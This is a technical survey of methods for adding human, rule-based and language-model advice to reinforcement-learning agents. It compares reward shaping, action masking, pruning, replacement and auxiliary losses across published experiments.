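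In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) had trained agents advise new ones in a simulated cleaning task. They found that the consistency of the advice mattered much more when they varied how obedient the learner was.

### Learning which method to use

Since none of the four methods was best everywhere, Yu and colleagues wrote an algorithm that chooses between them while the agent learns. It keeps a score w for each method, picks a method at random for each episode, with higher scores making a method more likely, and records the total environment reward R. It also works out how probable the actions of that episode would have been under each of the other methods. It then updates every score:

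wᵢ ← wᵢ + η pᵢ (R − wᵢ)

where η is a learning rate and pᵢ is method i's share of those probabilities. Suppose there are two methods with scores of 0, an episode earns 100, η is 0.1 and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The scores become 8 and 2. A method can thus gain from an episode it did not control if it would have acted in much the same way.

In Pac-Man with L = 1 and C = 0.55, the algorithm did slightly better than action biasing and control sharing. With L = 0.1 and C = 0.8, it learned clearly faster than any single method. Yu and colleagues also added unaided Q-learning as a fifth option and made the other four give wrong guidance from the 200th episode on. The algorithm detected the drop in reward and adapted. The fifth option matters because in Cart Pole, all four original methods did worse with random advice than with no advice.

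The algorithm calculates the shares from how each method would have acted, so it requires as much access to the learner as the most demanding method does. A simpler version could run outside the learner and use the reward per episode to choose only between reward shaping, control sharing and no advice. It would learn more slowly because each episode would provide information about only one method. In both versions, all the methods update the same action values, so the bonuses from an episode of reward shaping remain in the values that the next method uses.

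## Blocking bad actions from outside or masking them inside the policy

A method that needs a weight or an estimate of the teacher's accuracy can do worse in a comparison just because someone chose the wrong setting. A fixed rule avoids most of this problem. For example, "Never drop a passenger anywhere but at the destination" allows or forbids each action in every state, is always right, and needs no weight. An experimenter can put the rule in a program outside the learner that blocks forbidden actions before they reach the environment, or build it into the policy so that the policy never chooses them. If one learner does better than the other, the difference should come from where the rule is applied.

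### Refusing an action or ruling it out

Abel and colleagues explain action pruning with a small grid. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −200 for falling into a lava pit, and 0 for all other squares. Suppose the agent stands beside a pit and chooses to step into it.

1. The learner sends its action to the program as if to the environment.
2. The program finds that the rule forbids this action in this state, and does not pass it on.
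3. The program returns the unchanged state to the learner, with a reward of −200 or less.
4. The learner updates itself as it would after any other step, and proposes another action.
5. The program repeats this until the learner proposes a permitted action, which it sends to the environment.

For the learner, this is no different from hitting a wall that costs 200 points to touch.

Action masking instead changes the action scores inside the policy. A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its score. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all have a score of 1, and so a probability of 25% each. If the rule forbids the third action, the mask replaces its score with −100,000,000.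 The exponential of that is practically zero, so the other three actions get 33% each.

The mask also changes the policy-gradient update. If the agent takes the first action and receives a return of 1, the update without a mask changes the four scores in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. With the mask, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the forbidden action's score does not change. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the policy remains differentiable.

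A masked learner never tries a forbidden action, while a pruned learner has to try the action to find out that it is forbidden. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) adds that a penalty mixes certain information about whether the rules permit an action with rewards that are often noisy. A learner that receives both as one number has to average them, although a single refusal would be enough if it knew what the penalty meant. However, masking requires access to the policy's scores and a check of every action at every step, whereas pruning requires a check of only the action the learner proposes.

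### Pruning in Catcher and Taxi

Abel and colleagues tested pruning in two simple games. The first was Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, to which they added a large negative reward whenever the paddle broke a speed limit. They used an open-source implementation of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, as a black-box learner. A program blocked every action that would have broken the limit.

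Over 16 trials, the pruned learner did much better early on. By the end, after 400,000 actions, the unpruned learner had learned to avoid high speeds and its mean performance was close to the pruned learner's, but its total returns over the whole run were about five times worse. That factor depends partly on the size of the speeding penalty, which the experimenters chose. An unpruned learner has to incur the penalty to discover the limit, so the gap reflects avoided disasters at least as much as faster learning. The blocked moves and repeated states did no visible harm to the pruned learner, even though it had no information about them.

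The second game was Taxi, on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a taxi picks up one passenger and drives to a destination. The program blocked the "drop off" action everywhere except at the destination and returned a reward of −0.01. Abel and colleagues used this program with both ordinary Q-learning, which took a random action on 20% of steps, and R-MAX, which builds a model of the environment and assumes that anything it has not tried often enough is as good as possible.

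Pruning raised the cumulative reward of Q-learning, but it helped R-MAX far more, and R-MAX effectively solved the task after a small number of episodes. R-MAX probably gained more because it tries to explore every combination of taxi and passenger positions it can reach, and pruning removes most of them. The taxi can be on any of 100 squares, and the passenger can be on any of those squares or in the taxi, which makes about 10,100 combinations. If the taxi can't drop the passenger in the wrong place, only about 200 of these can occur before delivery.

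The same program, with the same rule and penalty, thus helped one learner much more than the other. As with the starting values in Mountain Car, a designer has to know the learner to predict how much an outside method will help. Abel and colleagues did not give the rule to any algorithm-specific method, so their experiments show a benefit from outside advice but not how much performance is lost by keeping the advice outside the algorithm.

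### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties for enforcing the same rule in μRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game. The agent had 200 steps to harvest resources with a worker, earning 1 point for each resource it picked up and another for bringing it back to base. To give an order, the agent first chose a map square, which determined the unit that would act. Usually only two squares held a unit it could use, so a random choice would be valid one time in eight on a 4-by-4 map and about one time in 290 on a 24-by-24 map.

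The agent trained for 500,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In one condition, a mask removed the squares without a usable unit. In another, the game ignored invalid orders and added a penalty of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1. The table shows the mean return over the last ten episodes, averaged over four runs. For the penalty condition, it shows the result with the best of the four penalties on each map.

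| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Mask when choosing only | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of −0.01 eventually did as well as masked agents, but they learned more slowly. On the other maps, no penalty taught the agent to harvest. Masked agents earned their first point within about 400 steps on every map, while penalized agents took between 2,000 and 17,000. Nearly all agents with a penalty below zero learned to stop giving orders to invalid squares, but they still collected almost nothing.

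The penalty condition differs slightly from pruning. An ignored order uses up one of the 200 steps, whereas Abel and colleagues' program pauses the environment until the learner proposes a permitted action. Pruning would therefore save game time, but it would not reduce training, because the learner still has to process every refusal, and on the largest map an untrained learner would collect hundreds of refusals for each valid order.

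The fourth column is also evidence about outside methods, though Huang and Ontañón did not intend it that way. It shows a variant they call naive masking, in which the agent samples its action from the masked probabilities but the update uses the unmasked ones. A program outside the learner could produce the same behavior by requesting proposals until it gets a valid one, provided the learner records only the accepted proposal. Recording only that proposal requires a small extension of the black-box interface, which Advise also needs.

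Naive masking reached nearly the same final return as the proper mask, and a higher one on the smallest map, where the agent learned to cross to the other side for more resources. But it learned more slowly, needing 12% of the training steps to pass a return of 40 on the 4-by-4 map, compared with 9% for the proper mask. The figures were 31% and 11% on the 16-by-16 map, and 49% and 18% on the largest. Under naive masking, the policy also changed far more sharply between updates, which Huang and Ontañón expect to cause trouble in harder tasks.

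These figures are rough because each condition had only four runs, but they distinguish two drawbacks that a simple comparison of masks and penalties would combine. Enforcing the rule through a reward penalty ruined learning on the larger maps. Applying it as a mask when choosing actions, but ignoring the mask in the update, made learning up to about three times slower and left final performance almost unchanged.

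### How a penalty spreads to the wrong states

Slow exploration only partly explains why the penalized agents obeyed the rule but failed at the task. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason. For example, an agent might have to walk right along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", which is invalid everywhere else. Each time the agent tries to descend in the corridor, the update lowers the score of that action. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet seen.

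Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of choosing the action when the agent first gets there:

π(descend | staircase) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions, and K grows with every update that makes the action less likely. With ten actions and K = 5, the probability is at most 0.0007, so the agent would try the right action at most about once in 1,500 visits. Actions that are rarely valid are affected most, because K has longer to grow before the agent can use them, and in many games these are the actions that complete the task.

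The bound depends on two conditions. The network's internal features for the new state must resemble those for the states it has visited, and Zabounidis and colleagues measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 in deep networks. The action must also be worse than what the policy does on average in the visited states, or the update will not lower its score. Zabounidis and colleagues require only that it be worse than the best valid action, which is not enough. A penalty makes the second condition very likely to hold. Rewarding the policy for randomness keeps the action's probability above a minimum, but it makes learning less efficient.

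Pruning feeds its penalties into the same network, so it carries the same risk. A learner that stores its values in a table, like the Q-learner in Taxi, doesn't have this risk, so the good results in Taxi are a poor guide to results with deep networks.

A program outside the learner may be able to reduce the problem by giving the learner more information. *VAM* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in chess, adds the set of permitted actions to the state. An action outside the set brings a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. A protocol program can do this because the method requires control of only the states and rewards. As the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy becomes the same as under a hard mask. This doesn't imply equal learning speed, because a learner with penalties still has to discover what the list of permitted actions means.

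Masking has the opposite weakness, since the agent learns nothing about the actions it never tries. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that a valid action loses score when its result is disappointing, while a forbidden action keeps its score and may therefore look better if the mask is removed. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, returns fell from 40 to between 17 and 34. On the three larger maps, these agents still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

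Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to predict which actions are valid, alongside its main task, and use the predictions as a mask when the true one is no longer available. In their tests, performance was about 2% lower with predicted masks than with true ones (43.2 against 43.9). The method also requires deeper access to the learner than masking does, because it changes the network's architecture and training objective.

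### Replacing an action instead of refusing it

A program can also send a permitted action in place of the forbidden one, so the learner doesn't lose a step to a refusal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* benchmarks three ways to enforce a safety rule. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either drawn at random or taken from a backup controller. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one. Masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions.

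The benchmark covered five learners, with ten runs each, on two tasks. On the easier task, balancing a pendulum, most combinations performed about equally well. The harder task was holding a simulated drone steady at a point despite random disturbances. The table gives the average reward in test episodes for four of the learners after training on the drone task; values closer to zero are better. TD3 and DQN are off-policy, and PPO is on-policy.

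| Learner | Random replacement | Random replacement with a penalty | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Averaged over all five learners, replacement did best during training, and adding a constant penalty for each unsafe proposal improved it further. Replacement with a penalty is strictly agent-agnostic because the program changes the action and the reward, and the learner receives no record of the swap. In this benchmark, a method that worked entirely from outside the learner therefore did better than one that restricted the learner's own choices.

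The methods did not always use the same information about which actions were safe, which weakens this result. With continuous actions, the mask had to be a box with the same center as the full range of actions, so it could exclude safe actions that replacement allowed. The comparison was fair with discrete actions, but the masked runs had standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.16, larger than the gaps between masking and replacement. Random replacement may also have helped by making the learner try more of the safe actions.

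The benchmark also tested giving the learner a record of which action the program executed. Control sharing depends on such a record, but it could mislead an on-policy learner, as discussed in the section on proofs. With discrete actions and random replacement, PPO scored −0.13 without the record and −0.42 with it. With the record, the program still had to intervene on 82% of steps after training, compared with 2% without it, so PPO had not learned to propose safe actions itself. TD3 scored about the same either way (−0.19 and −0.18). Knox and Stone succeeded with control sharing using SARSA, and these figures suggest that their success may not extend to PPO.

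### Choosing a substitute that keeps the learner's intention

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking from boxes to more flexible convex shapes. On four tasks, it compares these masks, which ran as part of the policy, with random replacement, which ran as part of the environment. All methods used PPO with ten runs each, and Stolz and colleagues tuned the masks separately for each task.

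The *ray mask* moves every action towards the center of the permitted set so that it fits. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the rule permits 0 to 0.5, so the center is 0.25. A proposal of 1 becomes 0.5 and a proposal of −1 becomes 0. A proposal of 0.625 is halfway between the center and 1, so it becomes 0.375, halfway between the center and 0.5. Random replacement would turn either 0.625 or −1 into a random number from 0 to 0.5.

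With the *generator mask*, the policy chooses coordinates in a different space, and a linear formula maps them into the permitted set. The *distributional mask* sets the policy's probability outside the permitted set to zero and rescales the rest, as a discrete mask does.

| Task | Share of actions permitted | Plain PPO | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
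| Reach a goal around an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Drone in two dimensions | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking robot with limited power | about 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | too slow to run |

Replacement performed as well as the masks on both drone tasks and much worse on the other two. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the permitted set is not too small. The walking robot task doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the smallest permitted set and the largest gap between masking and replacement. They do not report adding a penalty to replacement, though a penalty had helped in the earlier benchmark, so replacement might have done better with one than the table shows.

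Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO trains identically whether the ray mask sits in the policy or in the environment. The mask shrinks the actions, which changes their probability density by a factor that depends on the shape of the permitted set but not on the policy's parameters. The factor therefore drops out of the gradient, and the learner makes the same updates in both cases. By this proof, a program that receives only the proposed action could apply the mask's formula and train the same walking robot. This complicates the table's apparent evidence that staying outside the policy greatly reduces performance.

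Most of the gap between 235 and 1,942 thus comes from the choice of substitute. With the ray mask, a small change in the learner's proposal causes a small change in what happens, so the learner can still improve by adjusting its proposals. With random replacement, all forbidden proposals in a state have the same average result, so the learner can't tell which way to adjust them. When only 8% of actions are permitted, it is in this position for much of its early training.

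The other two masks fit the black-box interface less well. An outside program could apply the generator mask's formula, but the designer would have to change the policy's number of outputs, and the gradient would no longer be exactly right. Stolz and colleagues suspect the correct gradient brings little benefit in practice, but leave this question for later work. The distributional mask needs the policy's probabilities. Its correct gradient was too hard to compute, so they used the unmasked policy's gradient, the same shortcut as naive masking in μRTS. On the walking robot, the distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as much computation as plain PPO.

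### From programs to people

Programs supplied all of these rules and checked every step, using the exact speed of the paddle or a verified set of safe states. A person could take over some of these roles more easily than others. Masking actions on the largest μRTS map would require a person to judge 576 squares before every order. Pruning requires judging one proposed action, and replacing requires naming one acceptable alternative, as a safety driver does by taking the wheel. The methods that require the least effort from a person are therefore mostly the ones that work from outside the policy.

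Abel and colleagues describe how a person could hand the work of blocking actions over to the program. In a small task, the program stores each blocked action in a table, and the person can leave once the agent has tried every catastrophic action. In a large task, the program trains a classifier on the person's decisions and takes over when the classifier passes a test on new cases. They expect that collecting enough examples may take very long, and that the classifier will have to catch every catastrophe even as the agent's behavior moves away from the training examples. The person may also have to act well before the danger is obvious, since a fast car, for example, can't stop at the last second.

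The effects inside the learner should be the same whether a person or a program applies the rule. A person's penalties will spread through a neural network just as a program's do, and a substitute action close to the learner's proposal will still teach it more than a random one. The sizes of the gaps may differ, however, because ordinary feedback is not a rule. A trainer who presses the "bad" key often means that the action was worse than another, or worse than the trainer had hoped. A program that turns such a signal into a ban makes the trainer's mistake permanent.

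## Human and language-model feedback in deep reinforcement learning

Knox and Stone's learners and those of Griffith and colleagues stored their action values in tables or simple linear models. A learner that works from camera images or controls a robot's joints needs deep neural networks, which change how much access each method of adding feedback requires.

### What neural networks change

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in a state and outputs a value for each action. Because all states share its parameters, praise for braking before one corner can raise the value of braking before others, and mistaken praise spreads in the same way. Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values no longer holds, because it requires what Li and colleagues call "unrealistically strict conditions".

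DQN also learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that it samples at random for its updates. Each entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. With reward shaping, the stored reward includes the human bonus at the weight it had at the time, so DQN keeps learning from advice that the designer meant to withdraw. If the weight starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01% per step, it falls to 0.01 after 46,000 steps, but the average weight of the bonuses in a buffer that has kept every step is still about 0.22.

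When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a learner cannot list the value of every action and compare them. In DDPG, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the actor network outputs a single action and the critic network estimates that action's value. PPO's critic estimates only the value of the state.

An outside program can still shape rewards by changing the reward the agent receives, but it can't revise rewards already in the replay buffer. To remove old bonuses, or to apply an improved human-reward model to old steps, the designer has to store the environment reward separately and add the bonus at each update. PPO mostly avoids this problem because it discards its data after each round of updates.

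For control sharing, the learner must store the executed action, as before, which suits off-policy learners such as DQN and DDPG. With continuous actions, finding the one with the highest predicted approval takes a search or a second actor network, but both can run outside the learner. (When a person takes over the controls, the person supplies the action directly.)

Action biasing is easy to add to DQN because the designer can add βĤ to the network's outputs when the agent selects an action. DDPG's actor outputs an action without comparing alternatives, so the designer has to change what the actor learns, for instance by training it to maximize Q + βĤ. This requires access to the training objective, so action biasing loses its main advantage, which was that it did not change the agent's update rule.

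Q augmentation needed that access from the start. With DQN, it also changes the network's learning targets, which shift whenever the human-reward model changes. This happens constantly if the trainer gives feedback during learning.

### Adding approval to a deep Q-network

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, trained two networks side by side. One was an ordinary DQN that learned Q from the environment reward. The other learned Ĥ with Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network and replays past feedback. The agent used action biasing, taking the action with the highest Q + βĤ, and β shrank by 0.01% per step, as in the example above.

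They compared this agent with DQN alone, Deep TAMER alone, and a DQN that received each piece of feedback as extra reward. The tasks were an 8-by-8 maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.01 per step, and a 5-by-5 version of Taxi. A program gave feedback of +1 for any move that reduced the distance to the target and −1 for any other. To imitate a person, it gave no feedback on some steps, and in some tests it stopped giving feedback entirely after 30 episodes. The feedback could also be delayed by one step 60% of the time and two steps 10% of the time, and was immediate otherwise.

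DQN-TAMER did best in these tests, which averaged 30 runs per condition. In the maze, reward shaping beat plain DQN when the feedback was immediate but only matched it when the feedback was late.

The delay affected the two methods differently because they credit feedback to actions differently, which has little to do with where the feedback enters. Under reward shaping, the learner credited each answer to its latest action, which was the right one in only 30% of cases. Deep TAMER spreads each answer over the last three steps. DQN-TAMER therefore had a better model of the feedback, which also entered at a different point, and could keep using that model after the teacher stopped. Adding the same Ĥ to the reward of a DQN would have separated the two explanations, but Arakawa and colleagues did not include that learner.

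The simulated teacher used to test DQN-TAMER suited reward shaping in one respect, because its feedback couldn't trap the agent in loops like those in Frogger. Each move changes the distance to the target by one, so the feedback is almost a potential difference, and moving back and forth earns nothing. A survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), calls DQN-TAMER's improvement slight and doubts that feedback based on distance represents human feedback, which tends to be mostly positive and to change over time.

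In a demonstration, a small robot car learned to get through a physical maze from a real person's facial expressions. The software scored a happy face as +1 and an angry or sad one as −1, and it gave about 15% of the expressions the wrong sign.

### Turning labels into extra reward

In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) delivered feedback through the reward in Bowling and Skiing, two Atari games that DQN plays badly. Both games delay their rewards. In Skiing, for example, the part of the score for passing through gates arrives only at the end.

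A person watched recordings of the agent, slowed down if necessary, and labeled actions and states as good or bad. Neural networks learned to predict the best action in each state and whether the state was good. The learner then received a bonus of 0.2 for taking the predicted action and 0.1 for reaching a state predicted to be good, if an ensemble of ten predictors agreed closely enough. The bonus values stayed the same throughout training.

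Xiao and colleagues' agent averaged 187 points in Bowling over five runs, 21% more than a human expert. Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, had reached 70.5, but Xiao's team took the other learners' scores from earlier papers, so part of the gap may come from differences in set-up. Deep TAMER, which ignores the environment reward, had already averaged about 180, so most of the gain in Bowling seems to come from the feedback, regardless of how the algorithm uses it.

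They never used the same predictions to bias the agent's choice of action, so the experiment doesn't test whether it matters where feedback enters the algorithm. It does show how much the feedback model matters. With one predictor instead of ten, the average score in Bowling fell below the human expert's. Action labels alone worked almost as well as action and state labels together, but state labels alone were not enough to guide the agent. This agrees with Knox and Stone's experience with the state potential.

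FRESH uses reward shaping but is not agent-agnostic as built. It takes its recordings from the learner's replay buffer and computes the bonuses during the update, which keeps them current. An outside program could make its own recordings, but its bonuses would become outdated in the buffer. The agent tended to get stuck in places where it could collect bonuses, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty that cancelled the bonus whenever the screen barely changed.

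### Continuous feedback from fifty people

For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people with no knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. Each person rated the agent by moving a mouse pointer over a scale, which produced a value between −1 and 1 at every step. The program shifted the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the environment reward of a DDPG learner. After ten minutes the person stopped, and a network trained to imitate the ratings provided the feedback for another ten minutes.

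The agent worked from images in three tasks: bowling, finding a treasure in a maze it could only partly see, and catching an opponent hiding in a maze. In both maze tasks, success gave a reward of 10 and each step carried a penalty of 1. The highest possible rating only cancelled this step penalty, so the agent could not gain by wandering around to collect high ratings.

In the maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG alone, and it reached DDPG's level in half the training time. In bowling, the methods performed about equally. GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions by up to 50%, but that version used discrete ratings (good, neutral or bad) and no environment reward. Either difference could explain the gap, so the result does not isolate the effect of where feedback enters the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues chose to deliver feedback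 as reward partly because this lets them use existing algorithms unchanged, and Abel and colleagues make the same engineering argument.

A follow-up, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), comes closer to a controlled experiment. It reused the ratings of all 50 people, kept the same learner, still delivered feedback as reward, and changed only the network that replaces the person. It therefore compares feedback models, not ways of getting feedback to the learner. Ji and Chen had noticed that people rated nearly identical behavior very differently at different times. This fits Knox and Stone's suspicion that trainers gradually raise their standards, though lapses of attention could also explain it.

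GUIDE trains a network to predict each rating. Ji and Chen instead train a network to predict which of two stretches of behavior the person rated higher. They compare only stretches within the same five seconds, when the person's standards have had little time to change. Ten ratings in a five-second window yield 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, they count as a tie.

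With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this network trained better agents than GUIDE's network in all three tasks. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE's network in the treasure task. Having the networks of all 50 people vote produced the best agents in every task. In both maze tasks, these agents beat a DDPG learner with an expert-designed reward, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper bound.

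The vote used about 500 minutes of ratings per maze task, while each GUIDE agent used ten, so the comparison did not hold human effort equal. But the version without voting used the same ten minutes as GUIDE, and its results still differed. When a comparison changes both the feedback model and the point where feedback enters, as *DQN-TAMER* does, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

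### A language model's advice as values

A language model can replace the human teacher, and the agent can use the teacher's judgments as rewards, action values or a preferred policy. This should make it easier to keep the teacher the same while changing how the agent uses the feedback, but few studies have done so.

Wu (2024), in *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, reports large gains from changing the values directly. GPT-4o wrote code that listed states and actions, with positive values for helpful actions and negative values for unhelpful ones. Twenty copies of the learner, TD3 (an improved version of DDPG), first explored for 5,000 steps. Wu then trained the critics to output the listed values and the actors to prefer the helpful actions and avoid the unhelpful ones. After another 10,000 steps, Wu discarded the ten worst copies and let the rest continue.

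Wu measured speed as the number of steps a learner needed to reach 80% of the best baseline's peak. Over 20 simulated control tasks, Q-shaping improved on the best of four standard algorithms by an average of 16.87%. On four robot-arm tasks, its peak performance was on average 253.80% higher than that of the better of Text2Reward and Eureka, which both use a language model to write a reward function.

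Selecting the better copies makes the first figure hard to interpret. The table shows how many steps each version needed on the four robot-arm tasks.

| Task | TD3 alone | With advice | With advice and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | Failed | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Open a drawer | Failed | 275,000 | 265,000 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | Failed | 860,000 | 790,000 |
| Close a window | 759,999 | 365,000 | 215,000 |

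Discarding the worst copies reduced the number of steps by 4% to 41%, with an average of 17%. This average is as large as Q-shaping's entire advantage over the best standard algorithm, although the advantage was measured over more tasks. Wu describes no such selection for the baselines, which would probably also look faster with their worst runs removed.

The comparison with reward shaping is also uneven. Eureka is meant to improve its reward function over repeated rounds, but Wu allowed it only one round because each takes so long. Wu also acknowledges that Text2Reward and Eureka can raise the success rate, but scores them by the reward they collect.

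The advice clearly helped TD3 even without selection. But Wu always changed the critic and the actor together, so it is unclear whether the values or the preferred actions caused the improvement. Wu's proof that the learner eventually corrects wrong values assumes finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply to the neural networks in the experiments. Of the older methods, the pretraining that Knox and Stone dropped in 2010 is the most similar to Q-shaping, because the advice in Q-shaping sets the network's starting point and the network then learns on its own.

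### One teacher, several routes

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from cyber defense. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) tested four ways of giving a learner advice in CybORG, a simulated computer network under attack. Reward shaping had no measurable benefit, and neither did adding the teacher's recommendation to the state. The best results came from masking, which makes the agent more likely to take the recommended action, and from an auxiliary loss, which adds this term to the objective that the policy minimizes:

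−ln π(recommended action | state)

The auxiliary loss raises the probability of the recommended action regardless of which action the agent took. A bonus for following the advice has no effect until the agent takes the recommended action, which may happen rarely when there are many actions.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that staying outside the learner reduces performance, because an outside program could apply the mask as well as add bonuses to the reward and recommendations to the state. The mask described in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the probability of every action except the recommended one by a number that rises towards 1 during training. Like the naive masking in μRTS, it affects only the choice of action, so it would need only the same small extension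 of the black-box interface.

Tholl and colleagues then tested three combinations of these techniques on PPO, with ten runs each and a previously trained agent as the teacher. Reward shaping with the recommendation in the state did not improve early performance, even with a bonus of 2.5 for following the advice. Masking with the recommendation in the state did, but the agent fell below the unaided learner soon after the guidance ended. Masking with the auxiliary loss gave the same early improvement without the later drop, and the unaided learner caught up at about episode 170.

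The relapse resembles what happened to the learner with two levers when its trainer left too soon. Masking made the agent act well without making its own policy prefer those actions, and only the auxiliary loss trained the policy to follow the advice. Access to the training objective therefore helped here once the guidance ended, but while the guidance lasted, influencing the agent's choice of action was enough.

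In the final experiment, Tholl and colleagues used a language model trained on security data as the teacher. They tested it only with the winning combination, so this experiment does not compare routes. The guided agent started at an average reward of about 55, versus 25 for the unaided learner, and reached a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner. Some of that lead may be due to the researchers having refined the prompt over four versions and given the guided agent its own exploration schedule.

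### How strongly to follow a language model

When the language model recommended one action at a time, training on its advice for 80 episodes produced a policy that gave a single action a probability of 99.96%. An agent that had learned alone for 10,000 episodes gave its most likely action a probability of 55%. A policy as concentrated as the first hardly explores, so it is difficult to improve. When Tholl and colleagues instead turned the model's answer into probabilities for all actions, the average reward just after the guidance ended rose from about 59 to 68.

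*Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) uses advice from a model that takes images as input. It deals with the same problem by switching off the auxiliary loss when the critic already ranks the recommended action highest. For continuous actions, it switches the loss off when the recommended action is close to the one the actor would choose. Both rules require access to the learner's internals at every update.

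Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, mixed a language model's advice into the policy and weighted the advice according to the model's uncertainty. In a small grid world with three sequential tasks, guided agents earned an average reward of 1.6, compared with 0.4 without guidance. The uncertainty-based weight produced 45% more area under the reward curve than a weight that faded linearly. A comparison of two ways to integrate feedback could therefore show a gap that large just because the weight was tuned for only one of them.

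A 2026 successor, *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, first trains the language model on solutions from a search algorithm. Its agents therefore benefit from a program that can already solve the task, and any comparison with an unaided learner should account for this help.

Some studies combine reward shaping with policy advice. In *MAESTRO* (2025), one language model supplies both extra reward and a preferred policy, and the loss pulls the actor towards that policy. The variant with language-model shaping adds both to a learner that has neither, so a gain could come from either. Unlike reward shaping, policy advice can also be limited by the type of action. *LaGO* (2026) notes that earlier methods, which treat the language model's preferences as prior probabilities over actions, work only with text or a small set of discrete actions.

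### Language-model scores as a potential

Other recent work uses the model's judgments as a potential, which should leave the optimal policy unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds the potential with a model that takes images as input, so nobody has to write code that translates each state and action into text.

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model divide the task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how far a state has advanced towards the current one. If g is the current subgoal and Φ the score, the bonus is

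γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

They claim that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged no matter how wrong the scores are, but acknowledge that they have not tested whether it speeds up learning.

The claim is too strong because the terms cancel only while the subgoal stays the same. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal and reaches a state that scores 1 for that subgoal but 0 for the next. The next bonus subtracts 0 instead of 1, so the agent keeps a reward for completing the subgoal. An unnecessary subgoal can then make a detour worthwhile. This is a practical risk because, in a test on 20 grid tasks, an average of 5.3 subgoals per plan matched nothing in the researchers' own plans. Scoring s′ against the next subgoal would restore the cancellation.

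The final state also needs a potential of zero, which Hounwanou and colleagues do not require. They checked their claim on a three-state task where the reward is 1 for finishing and −0.1 for each step of waiting. They did not test a potential of −20 in the final state and 0 elsewhere, which with γ = 0.9 would make it best never to finish.

### Learning speed and final performance

The CybORG studies are the strongest evidence that agents learn more slowly when feedback goes through the reward, because the same teacher was used for every route. GUIDE, however, halved training time with feedback through the reward alone. The difference may be due to the form of the feedback. GUIDE's trainers rated every step on a continuous scale, so the learner received information whatever it did, while the CybORG bonus mostly gave information only when the learner had already found the right action or the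 right computer. None of these studies compared giving a deep learner the same graded ratings through the reward and through the choice of action, so the size of the performance loss is unknown for the kind of feedback that people most naturally give.

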